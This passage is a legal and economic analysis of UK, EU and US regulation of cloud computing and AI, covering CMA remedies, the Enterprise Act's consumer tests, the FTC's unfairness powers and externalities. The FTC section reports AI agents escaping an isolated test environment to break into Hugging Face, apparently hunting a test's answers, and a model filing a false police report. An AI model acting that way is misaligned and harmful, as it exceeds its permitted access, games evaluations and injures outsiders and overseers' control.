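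The companies would then have six months to comply with duties on interoperability and data portability, limits on favouring their own products, and some new conditions that the sources did not describe. If the Commission decides in December 2026, the rules would apply by June 2027, about 19 months after it opened the investigations. Britain, which started studying the market three years before the Commission did, would still be relying on voluntary steps for most of the same problems. But the European rules were written mainly for consumer platforms, and the CMA's tailored requirements might eventually fit cloud services better.

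The two authorities also differed on the importance of AI. The British inquiry group said in July 2025 that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. In June 2026 the Commission called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor". The authorities examined different regions and evidence, but some of the difference probably reflects how much more businesses were using AI a year later.

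### Would any order add computing capacity?

Most orders a competition authority could make would change who gets computing capacity and on what terms. Only a few might increase the amount people can use.

| Bottleneck | Most relevant order | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators sold on condition that customers buy other equipment | Ban on tying | Reallocates chips among buyers |
| Software licences that keep programs off rival chips | Ban on those licence terms | May add capacity if rivals have unsold chips or can make more |
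| Advanced chip fabrication | Duty to supply on fair terms | Reallocates production; no authority can deliver a new factory |
| Advanced lithography | Ban on exclusive contracts for parts | None until another company has a workable machine |
| High-bandwidth memory | Ban on publishing information that helps suppliers to coordinate | May add capacity over several years if suppliers were holding back |
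| Reserved but idle cloud capacity | End contract terms that stop a cloud company from renting it out | Adds usable capacity but no new chips |
| Barriers to switching clouds | Cap on egress fees; interoperability duties | Reallocates customers among providers |
| Grid connections | None; needs new power lines and connection rules | A competition authority can't deliver it |
| Export controls | None; needs a government decision | A competition authority can't deliver it |

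A price cap would be a particularly poor remedy for a shortage. In the earlier example of a supplier 50,000 accelerators short of demand, a lower price would leave those orders unfilled and might attract more. It would also make new factories less profitable. Price control makes more sense for egress fees, because the CMA was concerned about the cost of leaving a provider, not a lack of network capacity.

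Breaking up a large cloud company wouldn't immediately add any servers. Over time, two owners competing for the same customers might build faster than one, but they might also find it harder to finance large data centres separately. An authority would therefore need good evidence about economies of scale before ordering a sale.

Under Schedule 8, the CMA can require a company to do anything the CMA considers appropriate to facilitate the supply of a product. This could conceivably include building a data centre, but such an order seems very unlikely to be proportionate. The CMA's Board also said in March that decisions about sponsoring domestic capacity belong to the government. The CMA can, however, help the government buy cloud services in a way that gives smaller providers a chance. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*,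 those providers consistently described public procurement as a barrier.

### Four years in a market that changes every few months

Even the orders that could help may come too late. The table counts the months since Ofcom opened its cloud study.

| Date | Step | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ofcom opens its study | 0 |
| October 2023 | Ofcom refers the market to the CMA | 12 |
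| July 2025 | The inquiry group finds harm to competition | 34 |
| March 2026 | The Board chooses voluntary steps for cloud services | 42 |
| October 2026 | The CMA proposes to designate Microsoft in business software | 48 |
| February 2027 | Deadline for the decision on Microsoft | 52 |

The OECD has observed that AI developers stay at the frontier for only a few months. If the lead changed every four months, which is roughly consistent with that observation, it would change about 13 times in 52 months. An order based on one developer's lead in the first year might protect its rivals from a company that had since fallen behind.

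The cloud market changed much less. AWS and Microsoft led it when Ofcom began its study and still led in 2026, and the complaint about Microsoft's licences still applied. The delay cost customers money but did not make the findings useless. Chip fabrication and lithography also change slowly enough for a long inquiry to be useful, although the CMA has little power over the companies involved. Timing matters more for AI assistants in office software, because a business that spends two years building its work around Copilot may have little interest in an alternative by the time the CMA gives it an equal place in Word.

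## Who counts as a consumer

The cloud investigation was about businesses that pay too much for computing or can't easily change provider. Many of the harms people fear from AI would fall on people who aren't buying AI or computing, such as the target of a cyberattack or the neighbours of a data centre. Whether the CMA can act for these people depends on the wording of the Enterprise Act 2002, which sets one test for market studies and a narrower one for market investigations.

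### The harm that each test covers

Under section 130A of the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA opens a formal market study to consider how far something about the supply or acquisition of goods or services has, or may have, "effects adverse to the interests of consumers". It also assesses what it or others can and should do about those effects. The section doesn't list the interests that count, and the CMA doesn't have to link the harm to weak competition.

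Section 183, in *Part 4 Market Studies and Market Investigations*, defines a consumer as someone to whom a business supplies, or tries to supply, goods or services, as long as the person isn't receiving them for a business of their own. The definition doesn't mention payment, so someone who uses the free version of a commercial chatbot appears to be a consumer. A freelance translator who uses the same chatbot for work is a customer but not a consumer, because the Act uses "customer" for business buyers as well.

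The CMA's current study of private dentistry, which began in March 2026, shows how much the consumer test lets it examine. About 60% of patients pay for private dentistry at least sometimes. Cardell (2026), in *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study*, reported that patients can't make well-informed choices, that some regions lack dentists, and that government decisions about public dental care also affect the private market. She also mentioned people who go without treatment because they can neither find a public dentist nor afford a private one. The CMA can report on a shortage of dentists in a market study even though such a shortage isn't necessarily a failure of competition.

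Once the CMA has found an adverse effect on competition in a market investigation, it decides whether to act against that effect or against any "detrimental effect on customers" that results from it. Section 134 of the Enterprise Act 2002 limits such detriment to higher prices, lower quality, less choice or less innovation in goods or services. Lawyers often call this consumer detriment, although it also covers business customers. It can arise in any UK market, including those outside the investigation, and can affect future customers.

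The CMA can therefore make an order to address a harm only if the harm reaches customers through price, quality, choice or innovation, and only to the extent that it results from weak competition. If a bad harvest adds 10p to the price of bread and a lack of competition between bakers adds another 6p, the CMA can act only on the 6p.

Similar limits apply to benefits. When the CMA chooses a remedy, it may consider whether the remedy would remove benefits that customers get from the feature it wants to change. These "relevant customer benefits" are again lower prices, higher quality, greater choice or more innovation. If a dangerous technology were safer from theft because only two companies had it, the public's extra safety would not be on the list. The CMA might still consider that safety when choosing between remedies, since the Act doesn't limit it to the listed benefits.

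### Five cases

A woman asks an AI agent to book a hotel room she can cancel. The agent books one she can't, and she loses £300. She is a customer and the service was worse than the company promised, so the harm passes the form filter. Whether it passes the causal filter depends on why the agent was unreliable. If users can't compare agents' reliability before signing up, developers have little reason to compete on it, and the CMA could treat users' inability to compare as a market feature that harms competition. But if all agents make such mistakes because the technology is new, weak competition may not be a cause.

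Consumer protection law offers her a more direct route. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) stated that this law requires suppliers to tell people about an agent's risks and limitations, let them control how much it does on its own, and offer fair terms. Meta had already changed its terms after several weeks of discussions with the CMA, which didn't have to show a competition problem. These duties protect only the supplier's own customers, so they wouldn't help a restaurant owner if someone's agent flooded the restaurant with false bookings.

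An AI agent can attack a company that never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose a similar attack costs an online furniture shop £200,000, and the shop recovers £50,000 by raising its prices. The £50,000 passes the form filter because the shop's customers pay more. The other £150,000 fails because the shop lost money without paying more for anything or buying a worse product. But the causal filter would probably exclude the £50,000, because it is hard to see how a lack of competition between AI developers would have caused the attack.

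The result could be different if the shop had stayed with an insecure cloud provider because switching was too expensive. The shop would then be getting poor service partly because competition was weak. But any order would concern the cloud provider, and the CMA would have no reason to include the company whose agent carried out the attack.

**A household near a data centre** may have to live with noise from cooling equipment and may also pay more for electricity. A higher bill passes the form filter even if the CMA is investigating cloud services rather than electricity, because the Act covers detriment in any UK market. To pass the causal filter, the increase must result from weak competition. That might be the case if an electricity company could charge more because it had no rivals, but not if the data centre simply needed more power than the local network could easily carry.

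Although the noise seems clearly to fail the form filter, a tenant could argue otherwise, because the Act's definition of goods includes buildings and he is now paying the same rent for a worse flat. Even if the CMA accepted this, the claim would fail the causal filter, since the fans would be just as loud if ten cloud companies competed to rent out the servers.

Suppose a terrorist makes a dangerous virus with help from an AI model. The form filter would exclude the illness and deaths because they are not higher prices, lower quality, less choice or less innovation. It might admit the disruption that follows, such as closed restaurants, cancelled flights and expensive masks. But the causal filter would normally exclude that disruption too, because the terrorist may have chosen from a dozen cheap and capable models in a market where competition worked well.

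**People not yet born.** The Act refers to future customers and sets no date by which they must start buying. If weak competition held back research into new medicines, someone born in 2040 could in principle count as a future customer with fewer treatments to choose from. The CMA would need evidence that this was likely, and few forecasts over several decades would be good enough. The Act is stricter about future benefits, which must be likely to arise "within a reasonable period". Most worries about future generations have little to do with product choice. If a catastrophe prevented some people from being born, they would never become customers.

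### The argument that everyone is a consumer

These distinctions may seem artificial, since the people in the first four cases all buy food, electricity and many other things. The argument that the Act already protects them has three premises:

1. Everyone in Britain is a customer in some UK market.
2. The Act covers detriment to customers in any UK market.
3. Any harm to a person who is a customer is detriment to customers.

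The argument that the Act covers harm to everyone fails because its third premise is false, though the first two are true or nearly true. If a bakery's van runs over a man who buys his bread there, he is a customer and he has been badly hurt. But he has suffered no detriment of the kind in section 134, because his bread costs the same and is as good as before.

Serious harm usually affects some price in the end. The injured man may take time off work, for example, and his employer may raise its prices to cover the cost. A small part of the harm would then pass the form filter, but it would still fail the causal filter, because the accident had nothing to do with weak competition between bakeries.

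The argument works better for market studies. Section 130A has no list of forms that the harm must take, and nearly everyone counts as a consumer because businesses supply nearly everyone with something. On a literal reading, the CMA could study data-centre noise because the neighbours are consumers and the noise is against their interests.

This reading would make the word "consumers" almost meaningless, since Parliament could have written "people". The section is more naturally read as referring to people's interests in what businesses supply to them. The CMA's general duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers also supports this narrower reading. The difference has mattered little in practice so far, because even a very broad market study can't end in an order.

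The UK government has turned to a different kind of law for harms like sewage in rivers. *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) describe a Clean Water Bill that would create a single water regulator from parts of four existing bodies. The regulator would deal with water companies' finances and the pollution they cause. It wouldn't need to show that a swimmer was a customer, or that the sewage was there because water companies don't compete.

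### Wider harm in earlier UK inquiries

British authorities have discussed harm beyond price and choice before. In its 2020 study of online platforms and digital advertising, the CMA found that Google and Facebook faced too little competition. Businesses spent about £14 billion on digital advertising in 2019, roughly £500 per household, and the CMA expected higher advertising costs to raise the prices of ordinary goods and services.

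The CMA also warned that newspapers were losing advertising income, which could damage reliable journalism and help false news to spread. Some of this harm would fall on people who never buy a newspaper or follow the news, because elections affect them too. But the CMA didn't use this harm as a ground for an order. The inquiry was a market study, and instead of opening a market investigation, the CMA recommended a new system of rules for the largest digital firms, which later became the strategic market status regime. Its evidence about prices and choice would have supported the same recommendation without the point about democracy.

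The Competition Commission's 2008 groceries investigation, which led to orders, looked at how large supermarkets treated their suppliers. A supermarket might, for example, agree a price with a farmer and later demand a payment they had never discussed. The farmer sells to the supermarket, so he isn't its customer. The Commission found that such practices harmed competition because suppliers facing unexpected costs would invest and innovate less, which would eventually leave shoppers with worse products or less choice.

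The Commission ordered the largest retailers to follow a code of practice and recommended an ombudsman to enforce it. Farmers benefited, but their lost income alone did not justify the order. If the supermarkets had taken the same money from farmers without affecting investment or shoppers, the Commission would have needed a different argument. In both inquiries, the wider harm came from the same weak competition that harmed customers.

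An AI case could work similarly. Suppose businesses can't tell which AI agents have good security, so developers don't compete on it. If the CMA found that this harmed competition, it could order developers to publish the results of standard security tests. Customers would get better products, and outsiders such as the furniture shop would suffer fewer attacks by agents that criminals had taken over. The shop's losses could appear in the CMA's report, but the order would still depend on the benefit to customers.

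### The proposal for a consumer test

On 20 January 2026, the UK government proposed in *Refining Our Competition Regime* to replace the market study and the market investigation with a single market review, a reform that might have removed the causal filter. The CMA would have 24 months to finish a review, with a possible six-month extension, whereas a study followed by an investigation can take more than three years.

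The CMA currently has to choose a procedure before it can compel firms to provide information. If it opens a study and then finds that only an order would help, it needs a second inquiry under different decision-makers. In a single review, it could decide after six to twelve months whether to finish with recommendations or consult on a provisional finding of harm. Simple remedies such as publishing prices would take about another six months, and intrusive ones such as price controls would take about a year.

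A single procedure could also have a single legal test, and the government asked whether that test should be an "adverse effect on consumers". Its main reason was that the link between harm to consumers and harm to competition can be disputed, so a serious harm might go without a remedy even though it damaged people's trust in the market. The government had not fully settled the matter, however, as elsewhere in the same document it described the CMA's future decision as concerning an adverse effect on "competition or consumers".

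The CMA supported the consumer test in its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response. It argued that a market can work badly for consumers even when competition is effective. Its examples included firms that charge loyal customers more than new ones, games that sell extras to children, and payday lenders that let borrowers extend their loans repeatedly. It said the standard of proof would stay the same and suggested a legal requirement that every remedy be proportionate to the harm.

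The present test let the CMA act on payday lending, but it may be too narrow. In 2015 the CMA found that payday lenders faced too little price competition, partly because borrowers rarely compared loans, and it ordered online lenders to show their loans on a comparison website. That might not protect a desperate borrower who will accept any loan. The Financial Conduct Authority capped the cost of the loans, and it didn't need to find that competition was weak to do so. A consumer test would let the CMA protect such borrowers itself.

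The CMA also said that the new test need not depart significantly from the present system. This is hard to accept because, although the consumer test already applies to market studies, a single review would combine it with the power to control prices or break up a company.

This difference would remain even if the standard of proof stayed the same, because the CMA would have something easier to prove. Effective competition would no longer be a sufficient benchmark, so the CMA would need another way to decide what consumers should have had. Almost any product could be cheaper or better, and a firm that broke no law and faced strong competition might not know in advance what the CMA would consider bad enough to justify a finding. A proportionality requirement would help, but it would limit the remedy more than the finding.

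### What the new test would have changed

The reform would have relaxed the causal filter, since the CMA would no longer have had to trace the harm to weak competition. The person harmed would still have had to be a consumer. The reform's effect on the form filter is less clear, because the government didn't say whether it would keep the list of price, quality, choice and innovation.

| Case | Could the CMA aim an order at the harm now? | Under the proposed test |
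|---|---|---|
| User misled by an assistant | Only if weak competition helped to cause it | Yes |
| Company attacked by an agent | Only for costs that reach customers and result from weak competition | Possibly for costs passed on to consumers; not for the company's own loss |
| Household near a data centre | Only for the part of a higher bill that results from weak competition | Possibly for the bill; for noise only on a very broad reading |
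| Victims of a pathogen | No | Only on a very broad reading |
| People not yet born | Only as future customers who lose out because of weak competition | Unclear |

The very broad reading, the literal one from market studies, counts any harm to a person who buys something as harm to a consumer. This reading would matter much more in a review that could end in orders. If the CMA ordered a company to move its data centre because of noise, the company would certainly challenge the order in court, and it would probably win if the law still described the CMA's purpose as promoting competition.

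The last row is uncertain because section 130A, unlike section 134, doesn't mention future customers. If the government had copied section 130A's wording, people not yet born might have had less protection than they do today.

Business buyers could have had a similar problem. The consultation said the CMA should be able to deal with harm to "consumers and businesses alike", but a business that rents servers for its own work is not a consumer under the present definition. Nearly all the harm the CMA found in cloud computing fell on such businesses. Ofcom had still studied the cloud market under the consumer wording, so the problem may not be serious, but the government would have been wise to change the definition.

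### What the government decided

The consultation closed on 31 March 2026. The King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included a Competition Reform Bill. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright took the accompanying summary as confirmation that the government generally intended to go ahead, although it hadn't yet published a formal response to the consultation.

Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, reported "highly critical feedback" on several of the proposals, including faster market reviews. Most respondents had also wanted to keep the two procedures separate when previous governments suggested similar mergers. Much of the criticism in 2026 concerned who would make the decisions. The government wanted to replace the independent panel groups that decide market investigations with committees under the CMA's Board. At least half of each committee's members would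 come from outside the CMA's staff. Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) explains that critics thought the change would remove the "fresh pair of eyes" that checks the work of the CMA's executives. That check would be more valuable under a consumer test because the decision-makers would have more discretion.

The bill dropped out of the government's plans after Andy Burnham became prime minister. On 10 November 2026 Travers Smith wrote that the bill appeared to have been shelved, citing government sources who spoke of a shift in political priorities. The firm doubted that the criticism was the reason and thought the bill unlikely to proceed in the short or medium term.

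The UK government does not seem to have officially announced that the bill has been dropped. At the end of October, its web page for *Refining our competition regime* still stated that officials were analysing the responses. Travers Smith's list of what the bill would have contained includes the single review but not the consumer test. The government had asked for views on that test and apparently never announced a choice. The 2002 Act therefore still applies, so the CMA can order changes to a market only after it finds harm to competition, except in rare cases when ministers intervene on public interest grounds.

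## The US inquiry into AI safety incidents as unfair practices

The FTC can act against an unsafe product without showing that competition is weak, because it enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition" and, separately, "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in 1938, partly because of a dispute about a dangerous product. The FTC had ordered the company Raladam to stop advertising its slimming remedy as safe. In 1931 the Supreme Court overturned the order because the FTC had not shown harm to Raladam's competitors. After 1938, harm to the people who took the remedy would have been enough to support the order.

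### What makes a practice unfair

Since 1994, section 5(n) of the Act has allowed the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

The FTC may also consider public policy, but not as its main reason for finding a practice unfair. It couldn't declare a way of testing AI unfair just because the government wants AI to be safe.

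Deception has a different test. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) describes deception as a statement, omission or practice that is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The FTC doesn't have to weigh the injury against any benefits.

A 1984 case about tractors shows the difference between unfair and deceptive practices. Fuel could shoot out of a hot International Harvester tractor when the driver loosened the fuel cap, and it sometimes caught fire. The company knew this for years without adequately warning farmers. The FTC decided that the company's silence was unfair, because farmers couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about. But the silence wasn't deceptive, because the company had said nothing false and the accidents were very rare.

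An AI developer that promises constant oversight of its tests but doesn't provide it may be deceiving customers who care about safety. If it makes no promises but tests dangerous models carelessly, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness. Unfairness also suits harm to outsiders better, since the victim of a cyberattack has usually not relied on anything the developer said.

### What the FTC has confirmed

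On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The FTC had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Section 5 mostly applies to for-profit companies, so the FTC may be more interested in METR's evidence than in accusing it of anything.

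On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are compulsory requests for evidence, much like subpoenas, which the agency uses when it is considering a lawsuit. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the demands were sent and that they concern possible breaches of consumer protection law. Most of what the public knows about their contents comes from one unnamed person, whom Curi (2026) cites in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

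| Date | What the FTC did | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Disclosed the investigation | FTC spokesperson |
| 14 October | Sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC spokesperson |
| 14 October | Asked, in more than 50 pages each, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | One unnamed person |
| 26 October | Demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies | FTC spokesperson |

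If the unnamed person is right, the FTC is leaving itself room to bring either an unfairness or a deception case. Documents about incidents and safeguards would help to show unfairness, and the agency could look for deception by comparing marketing and privacy policies with what the companies did.

The FTC has not named the other companies whose staff must testify. The demands for testimony came on the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

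On 4 November, Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that the FTC had not taken formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony. This still seems to be the case in early December. The FTC has not accused anyone of breaking the law or said publicly which practices it might consider unfair.

### An investigation and a study

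The FTC had already used its other main power to gather information, the section 6(b) order, to examine AI safety. In September 2025 its commissioners voted 3–0 to study chatbots that act as companions, and the agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC asked the seven companies how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' attention, and what they tell parents about the risks. It also asked how they approve the characters that chatbots play and how they enforce age limits.

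Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) explains that the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce a section 6(b) order if a company doesn't answer it within 45 days. But a section 6(b) study can end only in a report, like the one on cloud partnerships. To find out whether particular companies broke the law, the FTC uses civil investigative demands.

The two inquiries also concern different people. The chatbot study is about users, especially young ones, whom consumer protection law readily covers. Many of the recent safety incidents affected people and organisations that had not used the AI system.

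### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its agents escaped a testing environment that the company had meant to isolate from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

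California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. His complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face said they did not affect any other datasets, models or applications that its customers use.

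Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs. He says the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. No court has ruled on his claims. OpenAI says that every major AI developer has faced the same challenge and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The case is under California law, but the facts would matter to the FTC too.

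### Who was the injured consumer?

Hugging Face is a company, and it was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked it. To treat it as an injured consumer, the FTC would have to show that a business can be a consumer and that the victim of an unfair practice need not have bought anything from the company responsible.

Courts have accepted that small businesses can be consumers under the FTC Act, whereas the UK definition excludes people who buy for their business. In *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), the defendant had taken over telephone equipment leases from a supplier accused of fraud. The customers included small businesses and religious organisations. A federal trial court in Illinois deferred to the FTC's view that "consumer" includes businesses and refused to dismiss the case.

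This precedent may not be enough for Hugging Face. Trial court decisions don't bind other courts, and the small firm that signed a bad telephone lease has little in common with Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy for almost $13 billion.

The authority is stronger on harm to people who aren't customers. Neovi ran a website where anyone could create cheques by entering bank account details. It did too little to check that the account belonged to the user, so fraudsters wrote cheques on strangers' accounts. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Neovi had caused substantial injury to these account holders, most of whom had never dealt with it. The fraudsters' involvement did not excuse Neovi, because the fraud was a predictable result of how it ran its service.

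Another appeals court had reached a similar result a year earlier in *FTC v. Accusearch*. Accusearch sold private telephone records to anyone who paid, and the injured consumers were the people whose records it sold.

The FTC would therefore do better to start with the owners of the five datasets. If some were individuals or small businesses, it could combine *Neovi* with *IFC Credit* without having to argue that Hugging Face was a consumer. Infobae describes another incident, in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police. That case would be harder for the FTC because a police force is not a consumer in any ordinary sense, even if the report wasted much of its time.

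### Was the injury substantial?

The inquiry would examine OpenAI's decision to test agents capable of hacking without adequately isolating and monitoring them. The easiest injury to prove is the cost of dealing with the attack. If each of the five dataset owners spent $20,000 checking what the agents had seen and changing passwords, the total would be $100,000, which is not trivial but is small for a federal case. In *Neovi*, the court also counted as injury the time and effort victims spent getting their money back, even if a bank eventually refunded them.

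The FTC can also rely on injury that is likely but hasn't happened yet. More than 80 losses of control would be good evidence that a careless test could hurt someone, though some were much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and most might have caused no injury. The FTC would need to show what the agents could reach and what they did there, because its policy excludes speculative harm.

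The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already rejected the kind of defence OpenAI might offer, that it never told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports his view that developers are responsible when a tool carries out their instructions, and that records of recent incidents show the systems were following instructions. His account is a little too simple if the developer told its agents to pass a test and they chose a target nobody had given them. But intent is not one of the three conditions, so the FTC would only need to show that OpenAI's way of testing caused the injury.

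### Could the victims have avoided it?

This condition is easier to meet for outsiders than for customers. A user who knows that a chatbot sometimes gives false answers can check them or stop using it. The owners of the datasets did not know about OpenAI's test and could not opt out of it.

OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face should have protected its systems better. Better security might have stopped the agents, but consumers only have to take reasonable steps to protect themselves. Someone who stores data with an established company can't usually inspect its defences. The argument would be stronger if Hugging Face itself were the injured consumer, particularly if it had ignored a known weakness.

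### Did the benefits outweigh the injury?

The FTC would challenge the weak isolation of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the relevant benefits are those OpenAI gained by not isolating the tests properly. If the FTC had to weigh all the benefits of such tests against the harm involving five datasets, it would probably lose, because the tests can show a developer that a model is too dangerous to release.

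Suppose proper isolation would have cost $5 million and delayed a new model by two weeks. The FTC would count the savings and the earlier release as benefits, and a faster release may also help competition between developers. It would compare these benefits with the injury that the weak isolation caused or was likely to cause. In the unfairness test, competition therefore favors the developer, as a possible reason to accept some risk.

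California makes a similar comparison in its lawsuit. The state argues that testing without proper safeguards could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In the example, the FTC would probably fail this part of the test because the likely injury is only $100,000. It could win if it proved a realistic chance of a much more damaging attack.

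On the present facts, an unfairness case over Hugging Face looks possible but not easy. The size of the injury seems a bigger obstacle than the lack of a customer relationship. The FTC might prefer a deception case if the documents show that OpenAI misled its own customers about testing.

### How far could the FTC go?

The *Neovi* decision could help the father from the voice-cloning example, who lost his savings to a fraudster. If the software company did nothing to prevent obvious fraud, the FTC could treat his loss as a result of the company's practices. Injury to health also counts, and victims of a virus made with an AI model's help are not excluded just because they never used the model.

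Ferguson has been cautious about such cases. In 2024 he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that the FTC needed proof of substantial injury and should not punish a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC withdrew the order against Rytr in 2025, after Ferguson became chairman.

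His position on agents does not necessarily contradict this. Rytr's users would have written any fake reviews, whereas OpenAI ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But a case about a virus would resemble Rytr more closely, because a criminal would have chosen to misuse the model. The FTC under Ferguson may therefore be more willing to act on accidents during testing than on misuse after release.

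### Can enforcement prevent a disaster?

Critics of after-the-fact enforcement argue that a company can't lose more than it owns, so it may ignore any damage beyond what it could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a test with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. The owners would therefore lose money by spending $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though it would prevent five times that much expected harm.

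The FTC's powers make this problem worse because it generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual method of getting refunds for consumers directly through the federal courts. The FTC can seek fines when a company breaks an existing order or certain rules. The maximum under its rule against impersonation is $53,088 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026).

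State penalties can also be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two would owe $400,000 in total. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The main reply is that the FTC doesn't have to wait for a disaster, because the Act covers practices that are likely to cause injury. The agency can use a small accident to obtain an order that reduces the risk of a large one. The order could require better isolation and regular outside audits for many years, with fines if the company disobeyed. In the example, an order would get the company to take the $2 billion precaution, which the threat of paying damages did not.

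This reply is strongest when small accidents with the same cause precede a disaster. Badly isolated tests may fit, given how many incidents companies have reported. The reply is much weaker for a danger that gives no warning, such as a criminal making a virus with a model that had seemed safe.

The FTC would also have to write an order that a court could enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a reasonable data-security programme, because the order was too vague about what the laboratory had to do. An instruction to "test AI safely" would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC could instead ban specific tests outside an isolated network, but it might have to return to court as models and testing methods changed.

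## When more competition raises external costs

When a product harms outsiders, more competition can increase the harm, because it usually makes the product cheaper and people then buy more of it. Competition authorities generally treat more competition as a gain, which can be a mistake in these cases.

The economist James Buchanan described the problem in a 1969 paper on external costs, corrective taxes and market structure. Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024), in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, credit him as the first to note that market power can partly offset an external cost. Companies make too much of a harmful product because they don't pay for the damage, while a monopolist makes less of it to keep the price up. Ending the monopoly can therefore leave society worse off if companies still don't pay for the damage.

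### A worked example

Suppose a factory that makes a cleaning chemical pollutes a river. Demand for the chemical is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in pounds and Q is the number of units customers buy. Each unit costs £20 to make and imposes an external cost of £e on the factory's neighbours.

Under perfect competition the price falls to £20 and customers buy 80 units. A monopolist has to cut its price on every unit to sell one more, so an extra unit brings in only 100 − 2Q. This equals the £20 cost when Q is 40, so the monopolist sells 40 units at £60 each.

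Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. It is 80 × 80 ÷ 2 = 3,200 under competition and 40 × 40 ÷ 2 = 800 under monopoly. The monopolist also makes a profit of 40 × 40 = 1,600. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus profit and any tax revenue, minus the external cost:

- competition: 3,200 − 80e
- monopoly: 2,400 − 40e

Monopoly is better for society once e exceeds 20. The table shows what happens when e is 30, with and without a tax of £30 on each unit.

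| | Units | Consumer surplus | Profit | Tax revenue | External cost | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Monopoly | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Competition with tax | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Monopoly with tax | 25 | 312.5 | 625 | 750 | 750 | 937.5 |

The best possible outcome is 1,250, at 50 units. The buyer of the fiftieth unit values it at £50, which equals its combined cost to the factory and its neighbours.

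An authority that looked only at consumer surplus would approve a change from monopoly to competition whatever the value of e. At e = 30, buyers gain 2,400, the monopolist loses 1,600 and the neighbours lose 1,200, so society is 400 worse off. Economists have long argued about whether competition law should protect consumers alone or count companies' profits too. Counting profits wouldn't help here, because buyers and sellers together still gain 800. (Some writers call that combined gain "total welfare", but it leaves out the neighbours.)

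*Audited Auctions* (2026) points out that when an auction awards an item to whoever values it most, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be. If a fraudster bids £10 for an advertising slot and a charity bids £8, the fraudster wins, even if he goes on to steal £5,000 from the people who see his advert.

But monopoly corrects for the damage only by accident. If each unit does £e of damage, the best number of units is 80 − e, but the monopolist sells 40 whatever e is. If e were 5, the total would be 2,800 under competition and 2,200 under monopoly. If e were 60, the monopolist would sell twice the best number. Monopoly would be worse still for a product with an external benefit, such as a vaccine that also protects people who haven't had it, because even a competitive market would sell too little.

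### Oil and electricity

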